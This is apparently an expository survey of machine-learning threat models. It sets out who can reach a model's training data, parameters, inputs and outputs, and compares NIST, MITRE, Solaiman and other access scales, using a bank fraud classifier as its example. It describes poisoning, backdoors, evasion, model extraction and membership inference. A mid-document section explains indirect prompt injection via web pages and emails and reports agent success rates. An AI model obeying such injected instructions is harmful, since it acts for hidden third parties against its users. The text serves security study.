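# Who can reach a deployed machine-learning model: measuring access to training data, parameters, inputs and outputs

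## The four things an outsider might reach, and what each attack needs

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Banks use such models to spot stolen cards, email services use them to filter spam, and chatbots run on very large ones that produce text. Anyone who wants to make a model fail, copy it, or find out what went into it first needs access to some part of it. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. Their papers normally set out a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attack that works in theory endangers a real system only if someone is in the position the threat model describes.

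An attacker might gain access to four things. The training data are the examples the model learned from. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training fitted to those examples and that determine the model's behaviour. Inference inputs are what people or machines feed the model once it is running, and outputs are what it returns. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners who could reach each of these in their own projects, and compared the answers with the assumptions in attack papers. A party's access profile lists which of the four it can read or change.

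### A bank's fraud classifier

A bank that wants to catch fraudulent card payments starts with a large table of past transactions. Each row gives the amount, time, shop terminal, account details and a label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for everything else. *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, part of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes the model as a function $\hat{y}=h(x,\theta)$, where $x$ is one transaction written as a list of numbers, $\theta$ is the parameters, and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. Training searches for the $\theta$ whose predictions best match the labels. The bank keeps some of the labelled transactions out of training so that it can test the model on them afterwards.

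The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a running model as one of five layers. Before a payment goes through, the card terminal checks things like the PIN and the balance, and fixed rules block plainly suspicious requests, both within milliseconds. The system then adds "aggregated features", such as the customer's average spending or the place of the last purchase. Hand-written scoring rules and the trained model both use this expanded data, and the model returns a probability of fraud. Finally, investigators call cardholders about the most suspicious cases and enter "genuine" or "fraudulent". Those verdicts go back into the system as new labelled examples.

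The training data are in the bank's archive, and the parameters are in a file on its server. The inference input is the list of numbers that the system assembles for each payment. Investigators see the full output, while the customer sees only that the payment went through or that the card stopped working.

### Reading, changing, knowing, acting

"Access" can mean being able to read something or being able to change it, and an outsider often has one without the other. If the bank published its old transactions, everyone could read them, but nobody outside could alter the bank's own copy. A shopper changes the model's input with every purchase but never sees the resulting list of numbers. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, separates an attacker's capabilities, such as control of training data or the ability to submit queries, from the attacker's knowledge. It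 adds that reading can matter a great deal to an attacker who can change nothing, because the strongest attacks depend on knowing the system.

In card fraud, an attacker's access can differ between parts of the same input. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) splits a transaction into three parts, $x=\langle x_c,x_k,x_u\rangle$. The thief controls $x_c$, which includes the amount, and knows but cannot change $x_k$, which includes the card number. The thief cannot see $x_u$, which includes the history of earlier purchases. Even a thief who knows exactly how the bank computes its aggregated features lacks the history needed to compute them. Earlier attack papers avoided this problem by assuming that the thief had put malware on the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing a card.

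A party's query budget is the number of inputs it can submit and see answered. Someone attacking an image classifier can usually try hundreds of altered pictures in private and then use the best one. In the threat model of Lunghi and colleagues, every query is itself a fraud attempt, and the thief may lose the card if it fails, so the query budget is limited by the thief's supply of cards.

The standard terms are white-box access, which means knowing the parameters, and black-box access, which means only being able to submit inputs and see outputs. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) makes the same distinction between an owner who releases $\theta$ and one who offers an interface for predictions. NIST's definition of "white-box" is stricter and also requires knowledge of the training data and the model's design. NIST calls everything in between "gray-box", which includes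 the card thief, who knows how such systems work but doesn't know the weights. Graded scales of access aim to make finer distinctions than these three categories.

### Outsiders, staff and clients

A third party is anyone outside both the organisation that runs the model and its clients, including the general public. Grosse and colleagues put employees and clients on one level of access and "3rd party, or anyone" on another. This separation makes sense because staff and paying clients get their access through a job or a contract, and the organisation knows who they are, can log what they do, and can cut them off. None of this is true of a stranger. A dishonest data scientist at the bank can also reach nearly all four assets, so a threat model that starts with one applies to almost any company and is little help in judging how exposed this particular system is.

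Because it leaves out insiders, a count of systems open to third parties understates the number that somebody could attack. The card thief also fits the scheme badly, as an outsider using a client's access. The survey's answer options for each asset (accessible to third parties, under access control, not accessible at all) do not distinguish reading the asset from changing it, a distinction that matters most for training data.

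### Two things called test data

Grosse and colleagues use "test data" for the inputs a model receives after deployment. NIST similarly uses "testing data control" to mean altering samples at deployment time. Elsewhere, "test data" usually refers to the labelled examples a developer holds back to score a model. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, for example, a client measures a model's accuracy on a "test subset" before accepting it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the EU AI Act's legal definitions, likewise reserves "testing data" for an independent evaluation before a system goes on the market, and calls the data a system acts on "input data".

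"Test data" can mean either the examples held back for evaluation or the inputs a deployed model receives, and access to one doesn't imply access to the other. A bank could publish its held-back transactions and still refuse every query from outside, or keep those transactions private and accept outside queries. An engineer who reports that "our test data are public" may therefore be describing a system that anyone can probe or one that nobody can. Calling what the deployed model receives "inference inputs" and the held-back examples the "evaluation set" removes the ambiguity.

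### Six attacks and the access they need

*Poisoning* alters the training data so that the finished model performs badly. The attacker may edit the examples or, in a label-flip attack, only their labels, for instance by marking frauds as genuine. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that is triggered by a chosen pattern in an input. The attacker usually plants it through altered training examples. For example, the bank's classifier might work correctly except that it approves every payment ending in 37 cents. *Evasion* alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, without interfering with training. A thief who notices that the bank blocks purchases above some amount and stays just below it is using a crude form of evasion.

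*Model extraction*, or model stealing, copies a model's function or parameters using its outputs. Typically the attacker submits inputs, records the answers, and trains a second model on the pairs. *Membership inference* determines whether a given record was in the training data. Attackers often use the model's confidence to do this. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) explains that high confidence often indicates a record from the training set. *Property inference* uncovers facts about the training data as a whole, such as what share of the bank's past transactions were frauds. Grosse and colleagues call this attribute inference, a name NIST reserves for guessing a sensitive attribute of a single record.

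The table lists the requirements that Grosse and colleagues collected from the attack literature, but merges their columns for knowledge and capability. Changing an inference input includes submitting a new one, and "sometimes" means that only some versions of the attack need that access.

| Attack | Training data | Parameters | Inference inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | read and change | sometimes read | no | no |
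| Backdoor | read and change | sometimes read | read and change | no |
| Evasion, white-box | no | read | read and change | no |
| Evasion, black-box | no | no | read and change | sometimes read |
| Model extraction | no | no | change, sometimes read | read |
| Membership inference | no | no | read and change | read |
| Property inference | no | read | no | no |

The row for property inference is too strict. The classic attack does require white-box access. The attacker trains many stand-in models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters and applies it to the victim's parameters. But *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) describes attacks that need only the predicted labels from a public interface, plus representative data for each possibility the attacker wants to tell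 apart. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) later introduced a black-box attack that beat the best known white-box attack in most settings. Hiding the parameters is therefore not a sufficient defence if the model answers queries.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that the attack reveals something about a dataset but hardly ever about a person in it. The exception is when all of a participant's data come from one individual, as with health readings on a phone. A leaked fraud rate would embarrass the bank but leave no cardholder worse off.

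Black-box evasion can require even less access than its row lists. An attacker can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to craft an evasive input, and submit that input to the target in the hope that it transfers. NIST cites several papers that do this without querying the target beforehand. Finding data to train the substitute is the hard part. Real card transactions are confidential, and the Fraud Detection Handbook reported only one public dataset, which covered two days and had obscured features.

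NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and deployed inputs, but it also notes that whoever controls the training code can plant one. Grosse and colleagues mention attackers who supply a model that already contains a backdoor. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, the attacker supplies the training code, the client runs it on private data, and the resulting parameters secretly store some of that data for the attacker to recover. An access profile made up of four assets leaves out all these routes, as well as ordinary break-ins, which, according to Smith and Ingram, are often more practical than the mathematical attacks for someone who already has a foothold in the computer system.

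### From access profile to attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of attacks that its access profile leaves possible. For example, the bank could deploy three versions of its classifier, all with training data that outsiders cannot reach.

| Version | What third parties can reach | Attacks that become possible | Attacks that become pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | nothing | none of the six | none |
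| Query-and-output | inference inputs, outputs | black-box evasion, model extraction, membership inference, property inference through outputs | none |
| Open parameters | parameters, inference inputs, outputs | white-box evasion, membership inference, property inference | model extraction |

In the closed version, the bank scores its own customers' payments and shows the scores only to its investigators. The empty row applies only to third parties who cannot make payments as a customer. A thief with a stolen card can set the amount and learn whether the payment went through, which is enough to attempt black-box evasion.

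Poisoning is also possible in principle, because investigators' verdicts on payments later become training examples. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that it is practicable, because such systems process so many transactions every day that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to add enough of their own to change the model. They consider evasion the main threat.

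Suppose the bank gives outsiders query and output access through a web form, where any shopkeeper can type in a transaction and get a fraud score without an account. A thief can now test transactions on the form and risk the card only once, instead of risking it with every query. Extraction also allows a stronger attack, because an attacker who has built a good copy of the model knows the copy's parameters, can run white-box evasion against it, and can then try the result on the original.

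In the open version, the bank publishes the parameter file, so anyone can run the model without limit and without the bank seeing. Nobody needs to extract a model that is already public, and Grosse and colleagues describe the attack as "superseded". Evasion still requires access to the live system. A thief can use the public copy to design a fraudulent payment, but must then make that payment with a purchase history the thief may not know. If the bank also released its training data, membership and property inference would be unnecessary because anyone could look up the answers. Attackers still couldn't poison the model, because they could read the public copy of the data but not alter the copy the bank trains on.

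### Changing inputs without an account

A language model complicates the column for inference inputs. The model's input is a single stretch of text that may combine the developer's instructions, the user's request, and material that the system has fetched from elsewhere. Someone who writes a web page or sends an email can therefore put words into the input without ever logging in. This is indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in outside content, which the model may then follow as though the user had given them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts the requirement as the ability to place content somewhere the agent will read it, with no access to the channel between user and agent. (An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as sending mail or running code.)

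*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) traces the weakness to the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data in what the model reads. Like the card thief, the attacker controls part of the input and cannot see the rest. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the attacker need not interact with the agent when the attack takes effect. The attacker often sees no output unless the hidden instruction tells the agent to send something back. An operator who requires every user to log in might therefore mistakenly report that outsiders cannot submit inputs.

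People already use this route. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed instructions to language models, some hidden and some open, on 11,700 web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, added results from two scanning services, and checked the matches. The search would have missed unusual wordings, so the true number is probably higher.

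In the main web crawl, site operators placed about 81% of the instructions on their own pages, often to fend off or identify bots. Only 220 of roughly 12,000 came from people whose only access was a comment box or something similar.

A model may not follow instructions that an attacker puts in its input. When Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models that had to summarise such pages, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. The instructions were mostly stock phrases, most commonly a demand for random numbers. Attacks that researchers design for a specific target succeed far more often. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites an evaluation of coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, with success rates of 50–80%. The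 tasks and systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but in both cases the attacker needed only a place to leave text that the model would later read.

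## How access is turned into a scale

Someone who hides instructions on a web page can change a model's input without submitting a query and often without seeing an answer. The usual terms, white-box and black-box, do not describe this attacker well. They fit best in research on evasion, where the difference between them matters a great deal.

### The two boxes

Researchers had fooled simple spam filters by 2004. According to NIST, two groups independently found in 2013 how to compute a misleading input rather than guess one. Given an input $x$, such as a photograph, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model mislabel $x+\delta$. To find it, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and shifts the pixels to increase that error. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker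 without them has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs on many queries, search by trial and error, or compute the gradient on a substitute model.

The term "black-box" soon covered attackers with very different chances of success. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) separated attackers who can query the target model from "blind" attackers, who cannot. Their blind attacker had only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits to train a substitute model and 50 more to check it. Even so, with alterations a tenth of the largest possible size, 66% of its altered images made the target return the specific wrong digit the attacker wanted. Hosseini and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker who sees only labels is weaker than one who sees probabilities. NIST now calls attacks that use only labels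 "decision-based" and attacks that use confidence scores "score-based".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, still use the old split between black-box and white-box access to the model, but they add a second dimension for the data the attacker holds. They note that much of the black-box literature assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. They exclude model stealing because it essentially turns a black-box model into a white-box one. An attacker's access can therefore change partway through an attack.

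Authors also disagree on what the terms mean, so two papers can both report a "black-box" result for attackers with quite different resources. The black-box attacker in Hosseini and colleagues' paper, for example, has data with the same distribution as the target's training data, which makes the attack gray-box under NIST's definitions.

### 164 attacks in 24 cells

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) divided "black-box" into four dimensions in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey paper). They collected 164 attacks on image classifiers, starting from a search of papers published between 2014 and 2023, and sorted them by what each assumes about the attacker.

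Query access here means the ability to test inputs on the target model before submitting the one used in the attack. A malware author may get only one attempt at a victim's virus scanner. At the other extreme, an attacker might have the model on their own hardware, inside an encrypted enclave that hides the parameters but lets them make unlimited queries.

Feedback is what the service returns. A classifier with $N$ classes computes a confidence score for each. The service may return only the most likely label (a hard label), the scores of the $k$ most likely classes, where $1\le k<N$ (top-k), or all $N$ scores. Top-1 feedback gives more information than a hard label because it includes the score of the most likely class.

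The other two dimensions describe the data the attacker starts with. Quality is how much its distribution overlaps with that of the target's training data, and the overlap can be absent, partial or complete. It is complete if the attacker's examples come from the same source as the training data, even if none of the examples are the same. Quantity is sufficient if the attacker can train a decent model on the data. Suya and colleagues set no threshold for "decent" because it depends on the task.

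An attacker who downloads a publicly available model benefits from its training data without holding any of it. Suya and colleagues classify such an attacker's data as insufficient in quantity and rate its quality by the data the model was trained on.

Combining the four dimensions gives 24 cells:

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
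| No overlap, insufficient or none | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
| No overlap, sufficient | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Partial overlap, insufficient | studied | empty | empty | one attack |
| Partial overlap, sufficient | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Complete overlap, insufficient | studied | studied | empty | studied |
| Complete overlap, sufficient | studied | studied | empty | studied |

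Half the cells are empty, including some of the most realistic ones. Eight of the twelve empty cells describe an attacker with plenty of data that resembles the target's only partly or not at all. For example, someone who attacks a private medical classifier using a big public image collection can download millions of pictures but can't sample from the hospital's records.

The top-k column contains only one attack, although Suya and colleagues consider top-k the most likely setting for attacks on deployed classifiers. Google's Cloud Vision service uses tens of thousands of labels, and returning a score for every one would waste bandwidth without helping ordinary customers. Clarifai's image-recognition models return scores for at most 200 classes. Most of the evidence about attacks that use scores therefore comes from settings where the model returns every score, which many real services don't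 do.

An attack may be possible even if its cell is empty. Let $S(a)$ be the success rate of the best possible attack with access $a$. If access $b$ includes everything in $a$, then $S(b)\ge S(a)$, because the attacker can ignore the extra access. A service that returns top-k scores is thus at least as exposed as one that returns only labels. Published attacks don't always follow this order, and a top-k attack that Suya and colleagues built mostly did worse than an existing one that ignores the scores. That result reflects the state of the research and is no reason to think that returning scores is safe.

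By the same reasoning, access doesn't fit on a single scale from low to high. Suppose one attacker can see top-k scores but has no data, while another has ample data but can't query the model. Each has access the other lacks, so the definitions don't determine which attacker is stronger.

The taxonomy by Suya and colleagues has no dimension for the number of queries. Ten queries and ten million both count as interactive access, although the paper mentions rate limits, cost and fear of detection. The paper also leaves out attackers who tamper with training, and its survey covers only image classifiers.

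### What an attacker can do, according to NIST and MITRE

NIST starts from the attacker's capabilities, and its current edition, from March 2025, lists six for predictive systems such as classifiers. Two are control of the training data and control of the source code, including third-party libraries. "Label limit" is a restriction under which the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. Model control means changing the parameters, for instance in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. The other two are testing data control, which means altering inputs to the deployed model, and query access.

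The list for generative systems, which produce text or images, has four entries. It repeats training data control, model control and query access, and adds resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will read while running. Resource control covers attackers who put malicious content in a web page, who previously had no category.

NIST says that query access to a generative model comes in degrees. Customers may be able to adjust the temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses words, or add a bias that makes particular words more likely. They may also receive probabilities with the answer.

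Almost every item on these lists is a power to change something. NIST records the ability to read the parameters without altering them as knowledge rather than as a capability. Separating the two is sensible, but it means that nobody can classify an attacker from the capability list alone. The lists also don't record how much an attacker can change, so inserting ten training examples and rewriting a third of the dataset both count as training data control.

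MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) serves a different purpose. MITRE is an American non-profit research organisation, and ATLAS is its public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, meant for security teams. Version 2026.07 has four entries under "AI Model Access":

- *AI Model Inference API Access* is legitimate use of the interface through which programs query a model.
- *AI-Enabled Product or Service* is indirect access through a product with a model inside. The card thief who pays at a shop terminal belongs here.
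- *Physical Environment Access* means influencing the place where a system collects its data, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign that a car's camera will read.
- *Full AI Model Access* means complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the set of classes.

Each entry has a maturity label. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means that a real attacker has used it. Access through an API or a product is "realized", while physical and full access are "demonstrated". The labels grade the evidence and don't rank the types of access by power, since attacks optimised with full access are the most effective, according to MITRE.

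Unlike the other schemes, MITRE's accounts for products that share an underlying model. Many products run on the same few models, so an attacker can look for weaknesses through a public API and then use them against an application built on the same model. A company might put its assistant behind a strict login and record that outsiders have no access, even though anyone can pay to test attacks on the underlying model elsewhere.

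### The provider's side

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts providers' options for granting access into six levels. It draws on systems publicised between 2018 and 2022.

At the *fully closed* end, only the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. In a *gradual or staged* release, the developer makes it available in steps. *Hosted* access provides simple input and output through a web page or chat window. With *cloud-based or API* access, customers' own programs can send queries, and some providers also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples. A *downloadable* model comes with its weights, and a *fully open* one comes with everything, including the training data.

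Providers decide separately whether to vet users, and Solaiman calls access gated if they do and public if they don't. A provider can gate a hosted model, an API or a download, but a fully open system is public by definition. Gating a download is unreliable because a user who passes the check can send the file to someone who didn't. The provider then can't rely on its list of approved users to know who has the model.

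Staged release is hard to place among the levels because it describes a schedule. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Solaiman classifies it as "staged", its original method of release, but notes that it might count as downloadable today. The image generator Stable Diffusion was supposed to move from hosted access to released weights in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A table that gives each system one level without a date can match the announced release but misstate current access.

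The gradient also puts access to several assets on a single scale. Training data become available only at the last step, after the weights, so a company that published its dataset but kept its weights secret would have no obvious place on the scale.

People can't always use what is made available to them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds three considerations: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (whether people have the skills and tools to use the system) and utility (what the system is good for, such as which languages it handles). The hardware can be expensive. By the paper's estimates from early 2025, running Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision and full input length took 12 graphics processors, which cost about $300,000 before the cost of servers. A compressed version needed eight, for about $200,000. DeepSeek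 v3, a Chinese model with public weights, needed about $256,000 of hardware.

An attacker can spend less than these sums by renting the hardware for a short time. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that users in general can do this. Smaller models distilled from the large ones ran on a personal computer.

API prices also varied. DeepSeek v3 cost $0.27 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of new input and $1.10 per million of output, while GPT-4 cost $10 and $30. A million queries of 1,000 tokens each, with 100-token answers, would have cost about $380 on DeepSeek v3 and $13,000 on GPT-4. API access to either model sits at the same level of the gradient, but the same money bought 34 times as many queries on DeepSeek v3.

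### One model under every scale

Suppose a company hosts a language model that anyone with an email address and a payment card can use through an API. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The API returns the chosen token and the logarithms of the five largest probabilities. The company keeps the weights and training data private.

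This is black-box access on the two-value scale and API access open to the public on Solaiman's gradient. Under NIST's scheme, it is query access with a rich output, and the attacker's knowledge is black-box or gray-box depending on what the company has published about the architecture.

Suya and colleagues' taxonomy was made for images, but it also applies to choosing a token, which is a classification with $N=100{,}000$. The feedback is then top-k with $k=5$. The remaining two dimensions describe the attacker's data, so they can't be filled in for the service alone, and the same service can fall into any of six cells depending on who attacks it. The taxonomy is therefore good for comparing attacks but awkward for describing systems.

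MITRE's catalogue classes the service as inference API access, but the probabilities are hard to place. The catalogue puts class scores under a separate entry, *Discover AI Model Outputs*, which covers outputs the end user was not meant to see, whereas this company documents them as a feature.

The three answer options that Grosse and colleagues gave practitioners would also be hard to apply to a sign-up page that anyone can complete, because such a page controls access but still lets third parties in.

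The disagreements become clearer if the company changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Two boxes | Suya and colleagues | NIST | MITRE's access entries | Solaiman's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops returning probabilities | same | top-k becomes label only | same capability, poorer output | same | same |
| Lets customers fine-tune | same | same | adds model control | same | same |
| Vets new customers | same | same | same | same | public becomes gated |
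| Cuts the limit from 10,000 queries a day to 100 | same | same | same | same | same |
| Publishes the weights | white-box | outside the taxonomy | adds model control; gray-box | adds full access | downloadable |

Only the last change alters the rating on every scale, and even then the scales give different ratings. MITRE defines someone with the architecture, weights and classes as having white-box access. NIST calls the same attacker gray-box because its definition of white-box access also requires knowledge of the training data.

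Of the five schemes, only NIST's covers fine-tuning, and the category it uses, model control, is too broad. It includes both customers who fine-tune a model and participants in federated learning who send in bad updates. A customer who fine-tunes usually gets a private version of the model and can remove its refusals without changing other customers' answers, while the federated-learning participant changes the model that everybody uses.

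None of the scales reflects the cut in queries. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At 100 queries a day, an attack of that size would take up to ten days with one account, or one day with ten accounts. Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries in their top-k test, which would take one account almost three years at the same rate. The same limit can therefore slow one attacker and stop another, but a scale that records only "query access" rates both cases the same.

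### What a good measure needs

An access record needs five things: who has the access, to which asset, whether they can read it or change it, how much of it they get, and during what period. The example company's record might begin like this:

| Party | Asset | Direction | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an email address and a card | inference inputs | change | 10,000 queries a day | since launch |
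| The same people | outputs | read | text and five log-probabilities per token | since launch |
| Owners of websites in the training set | training data | change | their own pages | until the company collected the data |
| The model team | parameters | read and change | all | while employed |

The company keeps its training data private, so outsiders can't read it, but the row about websites shows that some of them could change it. A single entry reading "training data: not accessible" would hide this. NIST describes an attack of this kind. Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their content before a developer downloads it.

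The party should be the people who actually have access. A provider may write "approved researchers", but Solaiman notes that users share passwords and screens and pass weights on. It also helps to state what someone must do to join the group, because signing up with an email address and passing a background check are very different requirements.

The asset has to be a specific copy, because changing a downloaded model affects whoever runs the download, while changing the one on the company's server affects its customers. For outputs, it matters whether the user sees everything the model produced or only what remained after filtering. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide such layers. An attacker who probes the service is then testing the model and the filter together.

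Amounts of access come in different units for different assets, such as queries per day, scores per answer, or the share of training examples that someone can alter, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Settings can also interact. If the company let customers add a bias to chosen tokens, an attacker could push any token into the top five, read its probability and repeat this for the next token. With enough queries, the attacker could get all 100,000 scores from a service that returns only five per answer.

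A more detailed scale leaves less evidence in each category. Splitting the query budget into just three levels would turn the 24 cells of Suya and colleagues into 60, for the same 164 attacks. In a survey, four assets and two directions already require eight questions about each party, before any about amounts or dates, and many respondents wouldn't know the answers. Coarse categories are often the only practical choice for collecting data from busy people. But where exact figures exist, as in a provider's documentation or server logs, it is better to record them and group them later, because nobody can recover a query limit from the words "API access".

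## What can be proved about each level of access

Recording who can reach what is useful only if differences in access change what an attacker can do. More access never weakens the best possible attack, but it may not strengthen it. Experiments can't settle whether it does, because someone may later find a better attack, but a proof can if its assumptions fit the system. Such proofs exist for membership inference, copying a model through queries, and finding backdoors by inspection.

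### When the loss is all that matters

Suppose an attacker who can see a model's outputs wants to test whether a record $z$ was in its training data. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under one assumption about training, also seeing the parameters $\theta$ would not help.

The loss $\ell(\theta,z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on $z$. For a classifier it is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when $p = 0.9$ and 2.3 when $p = 0.1$.

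Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different $\theta$. The assumption is that the probability of each depends only on its summed training loss:

$$P(\theta)\propto e^{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta,z_i)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how random training is. At a low temperature, training almost always ends with parameters whose loss is close to the minimum.

Let $L_0(\theta)$ be the summed loss on all the other training records. If $z$ was not in the training data, the probability of $\theta$ is $e^{-L_0(\theta)/T}/Z_0$, where the constant $Z_0$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $z$ was in the data, the probability is $e^{-(L_0(\theta)+\ell(\theta,z))/T}/Z_1$. Dividing the second by the first cancels $L_0(\theta)$:

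$$\frac{P(\theta\mid z\text{ in})}{P(\theta\mid z\text{ out})}=\frac{Z_0}{Z_1}\,e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}=e^{(\tau(z)-\ell(\theta,z))/T}$$

Here $\tau(z)=T\log(Z_0/Z_1)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. It is roughly the typical loss on $z$ for models that weren't trained on $z$. All the evidence about membership is in the gap between that typical loss and this model's loss.

If $z$ was equally likely beforehand to be in or out of the training set, Bayes' rule gives a membership probability of $1/(1+e^{-(\tau-\ell)/T})$. With a typical loss of $\tau=1.2$, an observed loss of $\ell=0.2$ and $T=0.5$, this probability is 88%. If the observed loss is also 1.2, it stays at 50%.

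This derivation treats the other training records as known. An attacker who doesn't know them has to average over the possible sets of records, but under the same assumption this average also depends on $\theta$ only through losses, including those on other candidate records. An attacker who can query the loss on any record therefore still gains nothing from seeing the parameters.

"Black-box" here means that the attacker sees the loss on the correct label. A service that returns only labels doesn't reveal this loss, and one that returns top-$k$ scores reveals it only when the correct label is among the $k$. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that label-only access is equivalent to white-box access.

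The attacker also needs $\tau(z)$, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic model. Attackers usually approximate it by training reference models on similar data. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) trains many of these models, half with $z$ and half without, and checks which half's confidence on $z$ is closer to the target model's.

Sablayrolles and colleagues also give a bound that holds at every level of access. Differential privacy is a property of training procedures that limits, by a number $\epsilon$, how much one record can change the probability of any result. If a training procedure has this property, no attacker can raise the membership probability by more than $\epsilon/4$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a prior of 50% can rise to at most 52.5%, even for someone who holds the parameters and every other training record. Differentially private training usually makes the model less accurate.

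### What changes under stochastic gradient descent

Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that this procedure doesn't produce the distribution that the 2019 theorem assumes. That distribution comes from a variant that adds carefully designed noise and shrinks its steps towards zero, whereas ordinary training takes a finite number of steps of a definite size.

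Their own theorem also has assumptions. The loss must be quadratic near the final minimum. Training must have reached a stationary state, in which the parameters keep fluctuating around the minimum but the pattern of fluctuation no longer changes. Removing one record must change neither the curvature of the loss near the minimum nor its value there. The proof also uses results on the noise in gradient descent that require individual losses to be close to the average.

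An example with two parameters shows why this matters. Let the loss be $50a^2+\tfrac12 b^2$, which is steep in $a$ and shallow in $b$. The points $(0.1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$ both have a loss of 0.5, so they are equally likely under the 2019 assumption. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise from random batches is stronger in the steep direction, which roughly cancels the stronger pull back to the minimum. With small steps, the parameters therefore end up spread almost equally in both directions around the minimum. The point $(0,\,1)$ is ten times as far from the minimum as $(0.1,\,0)$, so it is much less likely.

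Adding $z$ to the training data shifts the bottom of the bowl slightly. The best test therefore has to compare how far $\theta$ is from the bottom with $z$ and from the bottom without it. In a quadratic bowl, multiplying the gradient at $\theta$ by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature, gives exactly this displacement. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$, $g_0$ the gradient of the average loss on the other records, $H$ the Hessian and $n$ the number of records. Let $\eta$ be the step size and $\mu$ the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Without any penalty on large parameters, the optimal score is, up to constants,

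$$\frac{\ell(\theta,z)}{1+\mu}-\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac1n\left\|H^{-1}g\right\|^2+2\,(H^{-1}g_0)\cdot(H^{-1}g)\right)$$

The first term in the brackets measures how strongly $z$ pulls on the parameters, and the second measures whether it pulls in the same direction as the rest of the data. The loss appears with a plus sign, even though a low loss should suggest membership. Suri and colleagues argue, though not rigorously, that the bracketed terms normally grow with the loss and outweigh it.

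Computing $g$ and $H$ requires the parameters, so an attacker who sees only outputs cannot run the best test unless they can first work out the parameters from those outputs.

Suri and colleagues built the Inverse Hessian Attack from the formula and tested it on small models. Each score below is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5.

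| Data | Loss alone | LiRA | Inverse Hessian Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| MNIST-Odd (odd or even digits) | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 |

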